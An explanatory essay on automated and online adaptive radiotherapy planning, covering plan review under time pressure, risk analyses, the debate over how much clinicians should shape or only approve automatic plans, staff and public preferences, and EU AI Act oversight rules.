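Even the wording of a goal can change the dose, and nobody can correct the wording while the patient is on the couch. Ray and colleagues give the example of a pancreatic tumour with a prescription of 50 Gy, next to the duodenum (the first part of the small bowel). A planner could require the hottest 0.5 cm³ of the duodenum to receive less than 33 Gy, or require less than 0.5 cm³ to receive more than 33 Gy. These limits are practically the same, but Ethos keeps optimising a goal after meeting it. If the duodenum ranks above the target, the first wording makes the software lower the duodenal dose as far as it can, which may leave part of the tumour with very little dose. With the second, the software lowers the dose only in duodenal tissue receiving more than 33 Gy.

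The margin formula also carries over from session to session, so a wrong margin missed in the reference plan would affect every adapted plan.

A goal list can also become outdated. Ray and colleagues warn that when a tumour shrinks, the adapted plan may meet every goal but spare the organs less than the new anatomy would allow. RapidPlan predictions can help because Ethos recalculates them for each day's anatomy, but staff cannot view them during the session.

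In *Automated planning architectures for online adaptive radiotherapy*, Cui, Chan and Zheng (2026) raise the same concern about fixed priorities, since the organ that mattered most on the planning scan may have moved away from the high-dose region. They cite a study in which Domal and colleagues replanned 23 head and neck sessions with goals predicted by a neural network. Physicians reviewing the plans blind preferred the new version in 19 cases. The study was small and almost entirely retrospective, but it suggests that better plans were available for many of these sessions.

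### When neither plan is good enough

Ray and colleagues describe three options for when the adapted plan breaks a mandatory limit. Staff can deliver the scheduled plan if it is acceptable, cancel the session and start again with revised goals, or redraw a contour to steer the optimiser. For instance, they can draw an organ slightly larger than it is so that the hot spot moves outside the true organ.

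Redrawing contours gives staff some control over the dose, but in a crude way. It also leaves a false outline in the record, and the dose figures for that organ then describe a shape that does not exist. Ray and colleagues suggest a better long-term solution, which is to include an extra structure in the goal list that stands for no organ. Staff can then draw it wherever they want less dose. (Two of the five authors receive payments from Varian as educational consultants.)

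The scheduled plan is a useful fallback only if it still covers the target. If a clinic reduces its margins because it adapts daily, it's possible that neither the scheduled plan nor the adapted plan covers the target. Ray and colleagues therefore describe how to give the scheduled plan the usual wide margins and the adapted plan the narrow ones.

Other systems give clinicians more choice. Elekta's Unity, which combines a treatment machine with an MRI scanner, offers six ways to adapt a plan, from reusing the original beam openings to planning from scratch. Cui and colleagues cite average session times for prostate cancer of 15 minutes when staff only correct for position and 39 minutes when they also update the contours.

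### A choice with one usual answer

Staff nearly always choose the adapted plan. Shirai and colleagues put the figure at about 90–95% of sessions. Malygina, Salazar Zuniga and colleagues (2026) report in *Clinical experience with an online adaptive radiotherapy for prostate cancer* that staff in Homburg, Germany, used the scheduled plan in only 7 of 1,380 sessions.

Choosing the adapted plan over the scheduled one is often clearly right. *Evaluating CBCT-Guided Adaptive Radiotherapy for Pancreatic Cancer Using Synthetic CBCT Data* (2025) simulated 70 sessions with a lower-dose and a higher-dose target. The adapted plans met the coverage goal for the lower-dose target, including its margin, in 77% of sessions, while the scheduled plans never met it.

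Cui and colleagues cite an early prostate study by Byrne and colleagues in which the adapted plan met more of the listed goals in 78% of sessions, but staff selected it in 95%. So in at least 17% of sessions, staff chose the adapted plan even though it did not meet more goals. They may have had good reasons, such as better coverage when both plans met the same goals. But a reviewer who gives the same answer more than nine times in ten can easily stop looking for the exceptions that the review is meant to catch.

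### How long review takes

Most of the time goes into contours. In Homburg, the physician finished correcting the contours an average of 10 minutes after the start of the scan, in sessions that lasted 23 minutes in total. Malygina and colleagues also cite a study of 756 sessions for cervical cancer on Ethos, in which contouring took an average of 11.4 minutes and creating and selecting the plan took 4.6.

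Much of those 4.6 minutes is calculation. *Commissioning a standalone adaptive radiotherapy linac in a multi‐vendor environment* (2025) reports calculation times of about 90 seconds for a plan with fixed beams and 5 minutes for one with a rotating beam. If the cervical plans took 90 seconds, staff had about three minutes to compare the two dose distributions. Ray and colleagues report 2–8 minutes for fixed beams, which would leave even less time.

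The time physicians spend on the target can be just as short. Kalinauskaite and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Workflow for Cone Beam Computed Tomography-Based Online Adaptive Radiation Therapy*, studied 613 prostate sessions in which radiation therapists corrected the organ contours before a physician reviewed the target. When the therapists corrected two organs, physicians changed the target in 61% of sessions, and their review took a median of 5.6 minutes. When the therapists corrected five structures, these figures fell to 11% and 2.5 minutes. The software uses the organs to position the target, so the extra corrections probably gave physicians a better draft, but automation bias may also have contributed to the drop.

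### Who makes the decision

Shirai and colleagues report that a physicist typically leads plan selection and a physician oversees it, but practice varies. In the lung cancer programme described in *Leveraging CT-based online adaptive radiotherapy for dose escalation in hypofractionated radiotherapy* (2026), an oncologist leads the first of 15 sessions and at least one a week after that. Physicists lead the others, with a same-day check of the contours and the delivered plan.

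Some hospitals have handed nearly all of the work to therapists. *Transition from Oncologist- to Therapist-Led MRI-Guided Ultra-Hypofractionated Adaptive Prostate Radiation Therapy* (2026) describes a programme in which an oncologist attends the first session and afterwards reviews only the cases therapists refer. The hospital made the change after two years of experience and structured training, and found the therapists' work equivalent in accuracy and reproducibility. In Amsterdam, Goudschaal, Azzarouali and colleagues made therapist-only sessions the standard for online adaptive focal radiotherapy for bladder cancer (*Clinical implementation of RTT-only CBCT-guided online adaptive focal radiotherapy for bladder cancer*, 2024). According to Malygina and colleagues, such a workflow saved an average of 3.5 minutes per session, although therapists had to call a physician or physicist in 16%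 of sessions.

That 16% is encouraging in that the therapists did ask for help, but it does not show whether they asked in the right cases. Shepherd, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Online adaptive radiotherapy* for sessions led by therapists, but with formal assessment of their competence, rules for escalation and review after treatment. They also note that some countries' laws reserve adaptive decisions for physicians or physicists.

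### What the risk analyses recommend

Foote, McClatchy and colleagues (2025) examined the Ethos workflow at Massachusetts General Hospital in *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*. For each of 119 staff actions, they asked what would happen if someone omitted it, did it wrongly, did it at the wrong time, or stopped too early or too late. They identified 496 potentially unsafe actions, most of which came from people's interaction with the system rather than from faults in the system itself.

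The most common causes were distraction or accidental omission (20.1%), rushing (17.2%) and poor training (15.9%). Trained adaptive staff and oversight by a physicist were the remedies that addressed the most problems. The hospital now has a specially trained physicist review each adapted plan before the physician does, and another physicist review the session afterwards. (The percentages count causes that the team thought possible, not accidents.)

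*Failure modes and effects analysis for clinical implementation of online adaptive radiotherapy* (Balaji, Wegener and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 such analyses, which together list 300 possible failures. Almost half were classed as high-risk, and most of those arose while the patient was on the couch. One hospital rated the possibility that staff accept a poor plan because time is short as 4 out of 5 for both likelihood and severity. Another listed confusion between versions of a plan.

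These scores depend on who gives them, and Balaji and colleagues note that inexperienced centres tend to rate more failures as high-risk. According to Foote and colleagues, a team in Würzburg repeated its analysis after a year of treatments and found that some of its original concerns had proved irrelevant, while several failures had occurred that nobody had predicted. Adaptation does not necessarily increase overall risk. Balaji and colleagues cite a study by Colbert and colleagues in which moving from conventional to adaptive treatment lowered the median risk score because plans were reviewed repeatedly and checked automatically.

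The analyses disagree somewhat about how many people should be involved. Foote and colleagues added reviewers, but they also cite a study by Wong and colleagues that recommends fewer people in each session, all properly trained. Both approaches require reviewers who understand this particular system. An oncologist who doesn't know how Ethos derives a margin can still judge a dose distribution, but is unlikely to notice that a wrong margin produced it. In the debate by Cardenas and colleagues, Harms, who co-wrote *Best Practice*, uses safety analyses of adaptive treatment to argue that only experts with clinical experience can supervise automated planning. He adds that they build this expertise by working with the system and learning how it fails.

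### The cost of a longer review

Longer review is not always safer, because the patient's anatomy keeps changing during it. Zheng, Cummings and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Practice-Based Failure Modes and Root Cause Analysis*, reviewed more than 1,000 pelvic sessions in Rochester, New York. Staff aborted nine, four because gas had moved in the rectum between the two scans and two because the patient could no longer hold a full bladder. Stanley, Harms and colleagues (2023), in *A roadmap for implementation of kV‐CBCT online adaptive radiation therapy*, report two sessions that lasted about 90 minutes because staff had to start again after one patient urinated during planning and another moved.

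Suppose that one adapted plan in 100 is faulty, and that three more minutes of review raise the share of faulty plans that staff catch from 60% to 80%. Staff then catch two more faulty plans in every 1,000 sessions. But if each extra minute lets the anatomy shift too far in 0.2% of sessions, the same three minutes spoil six good plans. These numbers are invented, but they show how a longer review could spoil more plans than it saves. A missed faulty plan is worse than a spoiled one, however, because the patient receives it, whereas the second scan should reveal most spoiled plans, although the session must then be repeated.

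A badly written goal affects the dose in every session, whereas a poor choice on one day of a course of 20 equal sessions affects only a twentieth of the total. Careful review is therefore best done before the first session, when no patient is waiting on the couch. Ray and colleagues recommend that a physicist with experience of adaptive sessions check the goals and contour formulas at that stage. They also advise teams to agree in advance when to deliver the adapted plan, when to use the scheduled plan and when to start again. These rules leave less to decide under pressure. They also make the decision during the session more of a formality, which is acceptable if the rules are sound and staff can recognise a case that the rules do not cover.

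### Would near-instant planning help?

A planner as fast as AIRT would shorten the calculation to about a second, but the contours would still need reviewing. In the cervical cancer study, the process took 22.9 minutes from first scan to the end of treatment. Even if creating and selecting the plan took no time, this would save 4.6 minutes, or a fifth of the total.

Clinics have so far tended to use faster planning to shorten sessions. Homburg stopped using rotating beams for routine adaptive treatment because the plans took too long to calculate and were only marginally better. That is sensible when delay can spoil a plan. Shepherd and colleagues also point out that automated planning saves time only if decisions, contour review and quality checks do not take longer as a result, so a clinic that spends the saved minutes comparing plans will not treat more patients.

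The greatest benefit might be that staff could reject a plan with much less delay. At present, if they correct a contour after seeing the plans, the system has to produce a new pair, which takes several more minutes. Someone who has doubts about a plan therefore has a reason to accept it anyway. If a new plan took a second, they could correct the contour and look again, although independent software would still have to check the final dose.

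Fast planning could also give staff more than two plans to choose from. Cui and colleagues suggest letting staff navigate between trade-offs within preset limits, but this is still a proposal. Full navigation would often take too long with a patient on the couch, so two or three adapted plans with clearly different priorities would be more realistic.

However, different people may run the session each day. If one team favours the bladder and the next favours the rectum, the total dose will not be what anyone intended. Cui and colleagues therefore want rules and a record of each decision before anyone changes priorities from day to day. For example, the oncologist could specify before treatment which organ to favour when the goals conflict, and the staff at the couch would depart from that choice only for a stated reason.

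Clinics can also make more time for review by adapting less often. *Adapt‐on‐demand* (2026) notes that patients with stable anatomy may gain little from daily adaptation. Staff could deliver the scheduled plan to these patients without generating an alternative, which would leave more time for patients whose anatomy had changed.

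## Should clinicians keep direct control or only approve?

Online adaptive sessions leave little time to shape a plan. But staff make most plans before the patient arrives, so a hospital can choose how much of that work to automate. Two medical physicists debated this choice in May 2026.

### The debate between Cardenas and Harms

Cardenas and colleagues published a debate on whether developers should design automated planning systems to minimise human intervention. Carlos Cardenas of the University of Alabama at Birmingham argued for the proposition, and Joseph Harms of Washington University in St. Louis argued against it.

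Cardenas wants templates and scorecards to replace the tuning of each patient's plan, so that most plans run from start to finish without edits. A planner would step in only when an automatic check flagged a plan as unusual, and the software would guide the planner to a specific edit. Cardenas argues that planners vary too much, that automation saves time when staff are scarce, and that software can add safety checks.

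Harms wants software that adds to planners' skills. Planners who regularly work with the system learn how it behaves, look at its plans more closely, and can adapt a plan to an unusual patient. In his view, automation should raise the minimum quality of plans without limiting how good the best plans can be.

In his reply, Harms accepts that manual planning varies and that good automation makes plans more consistent and often saves time. He denies that either point requires developers to minimise intervention. Cardenas replies that the practical problems Harms describes, such as software that planners find hard to use or trust, are reasons to build systems that get the plan right the first time.

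Both want experts to approve every plan, and neither wants unsupervised planning. Of the five points of control in the first section, they agree that people should set the goals and approve the result. They disagree about the three in between, where somebody or something sets the weights, chooses among plans and edits the winner. If an automatic plan meets every goal and no check flags it, Cardenas would send it straight to the oncologist, while Harms would want a planner to look for improvements first. (Both write mainly about planners, so the debate hardly touches on whether oncologists should move the sliders themselves.)

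### Who should judge a trade-off?

As Craft argued, trade-offs between risks are value judgements, and the patient and the doctor who knows the patient are the obvious people to make them. Harms's example of the patient with lung disease shows why a standard compromise can be wrong.

A good reply to this, which Cardenas does not spell out, is that a value judgement needs a person, but the person can make it before planning starts. An oncologist could mark the lungs as a special concern, and the software could then use a template that gives them a higher priority. Harms says such information may be difficult or impractical to include in a system designed for minimal intervention. That is true of a planner whose compromise is fixed in training, but much less true of one with a ranked list of goals.

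Templates can cover only a limited number of cases, however. If each of six organs may need either normal or extra protection, there are $2^6 = 64$ combinations, and a clinic would have to test every one it wanted to use. It could reasonably prepare templates for the few most common departures and leave the rest to a planner.

Priorities written in advance also omit the trade-offs needed to meet them. A man with bladder trouble may want his bladder spared, but probably only if his rectum doesn't receive too much extra radiation, and nobody knows how much it would receive until the software has calculated some plans. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* describes emerging tools that supply benchmarks and help users explore trade-offs. For patients with a special concern, software could at least make the standard plan and one alternative, so the oncologist can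 weigh the extra protection against its drawbacks.

If the judgement belongs to the patient, though, a physician's direct control helps only if the physician has found out what the patient wants. There is little research on what patients want from a plan. *Quantifying non‐clinical outcomes of ultra‐hypofractionated breast radiotherapy in Western NSW* summarises an Australian choice experiment by K. Howard and colleagues, in which 420 participants preferred shorter treatment, staying at home, fewer local side effects and less difficulty with daily activities. Brown, Gallo and colleagues (2026), in *Patient preferences regarding radiation therapy for prostate cancer*, surveyed patients of a regional cancer centre about their preferred mode of treatment.

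These studies concern the overall form of treatment, whereas a planner has to weigh one organ against another. The same method would suit that decision too. Many patients could choose between a higher risk of rectal bleeding and a higher risk of urinary problems, even though few could choose between 3 Gy in the rectum and 3 Gy in the bladder. A clinic could at least use their answers to check whether its standard compromise matches what most of its patients prefer.

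### Is consistency fairer?

Two patients with the same anatomy and needs should get equally good plans, whoever is on duty. Cardenas calls the variation between planners the "technical and ethical foundation" of his case, because it makes organ sparing depend partly on luck.

Suppose one planner typically leaves the rectum dose 1 Gy above the lowest achievable value, another leaves it 5 Gy above, and each plans for half the patients. The average excess is 3 Gy. Software that always leaves an excess of 2 Gy is fairer and better on average, although the first planner's patients receive 1 Gy more. Software that always leaves 4 Gy is just as consistent, but worse on average than the two planners. Consistency is therefore a good argument for automation only if there is also evidence that the automatic plans are good, which Cardenas provides.

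Harms's position would let the first planner improve the 2 Gy plans to 1 Gy. Some inequality between patients would return, but no patient would be worse off than with the software alone, so this seems to wrong no one. The practical objection is that planners also make edits that achieve nothing measurable, as in Eindhoven, and some edits may do harm. If the first planner has found a way to spare the rectum without making the plan worse in other ways, the clinic should build it into the software so that every patient benefits. Harms points out that planners who work with a model notice systematic differences between its plans and what they expect. But a clinic can find these differences by having planners study a sample of cases instead of working on every plan.

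Fairness also requires treating different patients differently, and a standard template does not do that for the man with bowel disease. A mistake in the template also affects every patient, leaving no better plans for comparison. If ten planners each have a bad habit, each habit affects only about a tenth of the patients, and colleagues may notice the difference. Cardenas acknowledges that automation without proper testing and monitoring "simply allows mistakes to propagate faster".

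### Does routine control keep planners skilled and attentive?

Harms argues that people who have to interact with a planner inevitably look more closely at its plans, and that someone looking for improvements reviews a plan in more detail than someone who only checks it. This is plausible but untested.

Many planners share his concern about skills. In *Barriers and facilitators to clinical implementation of radiotherapy treatment planning automation*, a survey of 34 dosimetrists in California, 19 agreed at least somewhat that routinely using automated planning could make their planning skills atrophy.

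Cardenas's design might make this worse than he suggests. Suppose a planner makes 200 plans a year and software takes over 90% of them. The planner would then see 20 cases a year, all unusual, and lose the ordinary cases that trainees start with and that teach people what a normal plan looks like.

However, the loss of skill is a serious reason for regular practice but a weaker reason for routine editing, because a hospital can maintain skills without having people shape every patient's plan. It could ask each planner to plan one in ten of the ordinary cases by hand for practice and compare the result with the automatic plan. In the example, that means 18 plans a year. Cardenas cites a head and neck study in which manual planning took 64 minutes of active work per patient, so the practice would take about 19 hours a year. Nobody knows whether 18 plans are enough, but a hospital could find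 out by testing planners with planted errors.

The dosimetrists also had personal reasons for caution. Twenty of the 34 disliked automated planning because they enjoy optimising plans and do not want to give it up, and 21 worried about its effect on the job market. These interests are a reason not to treat the survey as a neutral judgement on how much clinician control patients need, though the dosimetrists' observations may still be correct. Job satisfaction can still affect patients indirectly if it determines whether experienced staff stay.

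### Is frequent intervention a sign of poor design?

Both debaters cite that survey's finding that 62% of the dosimetrists thought automated plans were difficult to modify and that this limited their usefulness. Harms concludes that planners need systems they can adjust, because otherwise they throw the automatic plan away. Cardenas concludes that planners should not need to adjust plans so often, and that having to do so is a design fault.

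The survey partly supports both Harms and Cardenas. Twenty-one respondents (62%) said they would be more likely to use automated planning if its plans were easier to modify, which directly supports Harms. But 15 respondents said automated planning took longer than planning from scratch, and 14 did not believe its plans were as good. Those complaints are about the first draft, so they support Cardenas.

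The figure is weak evidence either way. Only 34 of the 171 dosimetrists contacted completed the survey, so a rough 95% confidence interval for the 62% runs from 45% to 76%, even if those who replied were typical. Respondents rated their familiarity with automated planning at 2.6 out of 5 on average, and only 41% used it at least weekly. The survey ran from August 2020 to April 2021, and the tool respondents used most was for a simple technique that adds small fields to a beam. That tool has little in common with the machine-learning planners of 2026.

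The two conclusions are also compatible, because how often a planner has to edit a plan is separate from how easy the edits are. A good system would need few edits and make each one easy. Designers only have to choose between the two if improving one worsens the other, as may happen in an end-to-end network that has no objectives to edit. Even if only 5% of such a network's plans needed edits, a planner might have to start those cases again from scratch.

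Counting interventions can mislead designers too. A clinic that aims to minimise edits can do so by improving the plans, but also by discouraging staff from changing them. Cardenas's argument applies only to edits that correct defects. A clinic would still want edits that account for a patient's lung disease, however good the software was.

### Scarce staff and access to treatment

Many hospitals lack the staff time to plan by hand. Cardenas cites an American survey in which 10.7% of radiation therapist posts and 11.4% of dosimetrist posts were vacant. He also cites a meta-analysis by Hanna and colleagues of 34 studies and almost 1.3 million patients, in which each four-week delay in radiotherapy for head and neck cancer was associated with a 9% higher risk of death (hazard ratio 1.09).

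How much automation can help depends on what causes the delay. If the risk grows steadily with time, and if the delay itself is responsible for it, a delay of $t$ days multiplies the risk by

$$1.09^{\,t/28}$$

At Princess Margaret, automation shortened prostate cancer planning by 71 hours. Saving about three days would lower a head and neck patient's risk by slightly less than 1%. If patients wait eight weeks because there are too few planners, their risk is multiplied by $1.09^2 \approx 1.19$, so removing that queue would be a major benefit. The argument from access is therefore much stronger for a hospital with a long planning queue than for one that only wants to plan faster.

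Harms could reply that a department keeps most of the time saving even if planners retain some control. Suppose a department plans for 1,000 patients a year and manual planning takes 64 minutes per patient, or about 1,070 hours. If a planner spends ten minutes adjusting each automatic plan, as in the pilot by Huang and colleagues, that takes about 170 hours, so the department still saves about 900. Dropping the adjustments would save another 170 hours, which is useful but doesn't determine whether patients get treated.

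This reply fails where there is no one to adjust the plans. McGinnis, Ning and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers and Facilitators of Implementing Automated Radiotherapy Planning*, surveyed 30 radiotherapy staff in South Africa, Guatemala, Botswana and Tanzania about the web-based Radiation Planning Assistant. They found that 87% were very interested in using it, about four in five expected it to reduce their workload, and 60% expected to treat more patients each year with it. The staff worried most about their internet connection, and only a third saw the quality of the results as a possible obstacle.

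The staff completed the survey right after an hour-long class on the software taught by Laurence Court, who leads its development, so their enthusiasm may have been at its peak. Cardenas is also a co-author. McGinnis and colleagues did not ask whether staff wanted to shape plans or only approve them. Some respondents commented that they feared trainees would miss the chance to learn planning and hospitals would later need fewer staff. A country with few planners might then keep depending on the software, even for cases it cannot handle.

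### What the comparison with aviation can and cannot show

Pilots have supervised automatic systems for decades, so people in radiotherapy often look to aviation for guidance. In October 2023, ESTRO, the European radiotherapy society, held a workshop in Turin on fully automated treatment, with 31 participants from 12 countries. Several demonstrated software that went from a scan to a deliverable plan with almost no human input. According to ESTRO, participants then discussed whether to put the human "pilot" at the end, between contouring and planning, or nowhere.

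At first the participants hesitated to put the pilot only at the end, but by the second day many had changed their minds, and some had concluded that "human intervention only makes things worse". A risk analysis during the workshop may explain the change. The most severe mistake it identified was a person starting the wrong automation protocol. That is a good reason to check the choice of protocol, but it doesn't show that planners make plans worse by adjusting them, which is a different action.

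In *Is full-automation in radiotherapy treatment planning ready for take off?*, Callens, Malone and colleagues (2024), a working group from the workshop, later took a more cautious view. They propose levels of automation for radiotherapy, drawn from aviation, and describe what people still have to do at each level. They warn of complacency, overreliance, too much data, poor training, and people focusing on one thing and missing another. Their remedies include checklists and dividing the work according to what people and software each do best. They also consider human judgement irreplaceable in complex clinical situations. Cardenas is a co-author, which again suggests that he and Harms disagree less than the debate format implies.

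Levels of automation are a useful shorthand, but they do not settle whether clinicians should keep direct control or only approve plans. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) proposes three levels for medical software agents, and the last column of the table below applies them to planning.

| Level | What the software does | What the clinician does | Example in planning |
|---|---|---|---|
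| Assisted | Responds to requests and prepares drafts | Confirms every decision | Suggested objectives that a planner edits |
| Cooperative | Carries out a series of tasks and presents the result | Reviews the result before anyone acts on it, and can override it | A finished plan that an oncologist approves |
| Fully autonomous | Completes the whole workflow | Deals with exceptions | Treatment with a plan that nobody has approved |

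Cardenas and Harms both want the cooperative level, but only one would have planners shape most plans. Because a single label can hide such differences, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting separately what the machine can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input, and who sets goals, approves, overrides and takes responsibility for the result.

Treatment planning also differs from aviation in how the aim is set. A pilot normally uses the autopilot for an aim that everyone on board shares, which is to land safely at the same airport. In planning, a better result for the rectum may mean a worse one for the bladder, so the person in charge has to choose the aim as well as reach it. The comparison with autopilot is of little help in deciding who should make that choice.

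Feedback is also slower in radiotherapy than in flying. A pilot usually notices a poor correction within seconds, but a planner who accepts too much dose to the rectum may never find out, because the injury can appear years later and also occurs in many patients with good plans. Staff therefore learn less from experience with automatic plans than pilots do from flying, which makes deliberate tests more important.

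An oncologist who doubts a plan can usually leave it until the next morning and ask a colleague, whereas a pilot may have to take over a moving aircraft immediately. Much of the danger in handing control back to a person comes from the lack of time, so the lesson from aviation applies mainly to adaptive sessions, where time is short.

### What staff and the public prefer

The most detailed evidence on what staff want comes from Australia. Lewandowska, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning*, recruited 82 professionals, including 43 radiation therapists, 24 medical physicists and 9 radiation oncologists, for a discrete choice experiment. Each participant made 12 choices, each between two hypothetical planning systems, and the researchers inferred from these choices how much each feature mattered. The systems differed in how accurately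 they outlined organs, whether they needed a clinician's approval, how well they explained their output, whether they connected to existing software, and how much time they saved.

The researchers converted every feature into minutes. If autonomy makes a system 0.64 points less attractive, for instance, and each minute saved per patient makes it 0.02 points more attractive, an autonomous system has to save

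$$\frac{0.64}{0.02} = 32 \text{ minutes}$$

to be as attractive as one that needs approval. (The two scores are invented, but 32 minutes is the actual result.)

| Feature | Compared with | Value in minutes per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate organ contours | Same accuracy as by hand | −111 |
| More accurate organ contours | Same accuracy as by hand | +43 |
| Autonomous | Needs a clinician's approval | −32 |
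| Basic explanations | No explanations | +59 |
| In-depth explanations | No explanations | +56 |
| Fully integrated | Separate from existing software | +38 |

On average, participants therefore valued explanations more than the requirement for approval, and valued basic explanations about as much as in-depth ones. But when Lewandowska and colleagues sorted the participants into two groups by their choices, the larger group, about 74%, showed no clear preference between autonomous systems and systems that need approval. The other 26% strongly preferred approval, wanted in-depth explanations, and did not clearly value saving time. A second analysis allowed preferences to vary between individual participants. If those preferences follow a bell curve with the reported mean and spread, about 29% of professionals would prefer the autonomous system.

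The experiment defined an "assistive" system as one that requires a clinician's verification and sign-off, and an "autonomous" one as needing no human intervention. Participants were therefore choosing between approving plans and having no role in them. Cardenas and Harms already agree that clinicians should at least approve plans, and the results cannot show whether staff would give up 30 minutes per patient to shape a plan themselves. The sample also included only nine oncologists, and people with strong opinions about AI were more likely to volunteer.

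Other evidence suggests that staff like automation that prepares a draft. HospiMedica's *Radiotherapy Professionals Embrace AI as a Clinical Support Tool* (2026) reports on research by King's College London at five English cancer centres, where staff were overwhelmingly positive about software that drafts organ contours. *Automation and artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning* predicts that radiation therapists will spend more of their time on clinical reasoning and decisions. It also advises against letting AI replace all human checks, since the models can make errors too.

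The general public also seems to want a clinician involved. In *Preferences for Adopting Artificial Intelligence in Radiation Therapy Treatment* (2026), Lewandowska and colleagues put similar choices to a representative sample of 533 Australians. Respondents preferred accurate systems, shorter delays and clinician oversight, and were willing to pay for more oversight. They fell into four groups that weighed cost, speed and ethical concerns differently. Cheng and Yu's letter about the study, *Quantifying Accuracy and Cost in Public Preferences for Artificial Intelligence*, identifies accuracy and clinician oversight as what the public valued most. But here too, the alternative to oversight was full autonomy. Most respondents were presumably not facing radiotherapy, and someone just diagnosed might care more about delay or side effects.

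Hospitals also differ in what they tell patients. At the university hospital in Leipzig, patients must give written consent when AI is used in delivering their treatment, according to *Digital support and artificial intelligence in cancer patients undergoing radiation therapy*. The Australian professionals showed no clear support for mentioning AI in consent forms.

### Can someone answer for a plan they could only accept or reject?

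Harms worries that staff will blame the algorithm when a plan goes wrong, as some already do with automatic contours. Philosophers and engineers use the term "responsibility gap" for a related problem, in which a machine takes over part of a task, something goes wrong, and nobody had enough control to be fairly held responsible. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes this concern for self-driving cars and distinguishes strategic, tactical and operational control. For example, a driver might choose the destination (strategic) and leave the overtaking (tactical) and steering (operational) to the car.

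In planning, the prescription and the organ limits are strategic, the compromise between organs is tactical, and the leaf positions are operational. No one expects an oncologist to choose leaf positions, so giving up control does not in itself remove responsibility. An oncologist who writes the goals and then approves the plan has a real influence on it, much more than one who approves a plan made from somebody else's template.

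A person can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they have enough information to recognise a fault, a workable alternative, and enough time to use it. Whether a clinician who only approves plans has all three depends on the fault.

| Fault | Could the approver recognise it? | Who could best have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous hot spot in the spinal cord | Yes, from the dose distribution | The approver |
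| A safety margin that is too small | Probably not | Whoever entered it, and the developer who gave no warning |
| Avoidable dose in the rectum, within the limit | Only by comparison with another plan | Whoever tuned the planner, and the hospital that tested it |

An approver who had no part in making the plan can still fairly be held responsible for the hot spot. Blaming the approver for the avoidable rectum dose seems unfair unless the software also offered an alternative or an independent estimate of the achievable dose. Under the American guideline, the oncologist is nevertheless responsible for the plan's quality. If hospitals keep that rule, they should give oncologists the means to fulfil that responsibility.

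The option to reject a plan also has to be realistic. Rejection gives the oncologist real power if a planner can have a better version ready by the afternoon. If no planner is available, or the software produces the same plan again, rejection delays the patient's treatment, and the oncologist will understandably accept a mediocre plan.

An oncologist who adjusts a plan with sliders becomes more responsible for the compromise, but no better placed to notice a wrong margin. The sliders could even help others avoid blame, for example if a manufacturer can say that the user chose the setting. *The robotic PIANO*, a 2026 review of robotic surgery, recommends stating for every automated function where it may operate, how it can fail, how it hands over to a person, who may override it and who is accountable. A hospital could write such a list for its planning software before treating the first patient,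 naming both the person who answers for the templates and the person who approves the plan.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight, does not yet apply to planning software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rule to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the previous date was 2 August 2027, and the group includes medical devices, which remain subject to both the AI Act and medical device law. A learned planner will normally belong to this group because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. A planner that merely follows a fixed, ranked list of goals might not count as AI, although its list determines the compromise just as firmly.

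From then on, under the European Commission's *Article 14*, manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures should suit the risk and the system's autonomy, and the hospital may have to carry out some of them. The table lists what the person overseeing the system must be able to do and gives one interpretation of whether a planning system would comply if clinicians could only accept or reject its plans.

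| What the overseer must be able to do | Planner with approval only |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Depends on training and on the manufacturer's information |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Depends on training |
| Interpret its output correctly | The dose is clear, but the reasons for the compromise may not be |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Yes, by rejecting the plan |
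| Intervene or stop it safely | Yes, as long as treatment waits for approval |

Article 14 therefore does not require sliders or any other way to shape a plan. A manufacturer could probably comply with a planner of the kind Cardenas wants, if reviewers are properly trained and have enough information to judge the result. Harms could argue, under the first requirement, that people who never work with a planner will not understand its limits. The requirement to stay aware of over-reliance is weak, because people can know about automation bias and still defer to the software.

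Many automated planners may stay outside these rules for longer. A model on the market before 2 August 2028 has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and the manufacturer can keep selling new copies of the unchanged version. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Manufacturers and hospitals must already take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI.

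European data protection law also constrains automation by giving people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* distinguishes systems that make suggestions, which a health professional can accept or reject, from systems that make the decision and involve a human only in certain cases. Cardenas's proposal belongs to the first group because a clinical team approves every plan. If a hospital later let unflagged plans go straight to treatment, its system would belong to the second.

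In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long regulated radiotherapy planning systems as moderate-risk medical devices. A manufacturer usually has to show that a new system is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. This process concerns the product, and the country has no general federal equivalent of Article 14, which sets out what a human overseer must be able to do. State law, hospital policy and professional guidelines mostly determine who has to approve a plan. Surgery gives some idea of how cautious the market has been so far. *The robotic PIANO* notes that most of the surgical robots the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023 had low levels of autonomy.

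The most specific guidance comes from two professional societies, ESTRO and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. Their guideline, *A Joint Estro and Aapm Guideline for Development, Clinical Validation and Reporting* (Hurkmans, Bibault and Brock, 2024), contains 19 statements on AI in radiotherapy, covering topics such as treatment planning, adaptive treatment, testing, updates and ethics. Hurkmans and colleagues agreed on the topics through several rounds of consultation and graded each statement as recommended or highly recommended, so none is a legal duty. Both debaters cite the guideline, Cardenas to argue for careful validation and commissioning, and Harms to argue that staff must be able to understand when a system fails.
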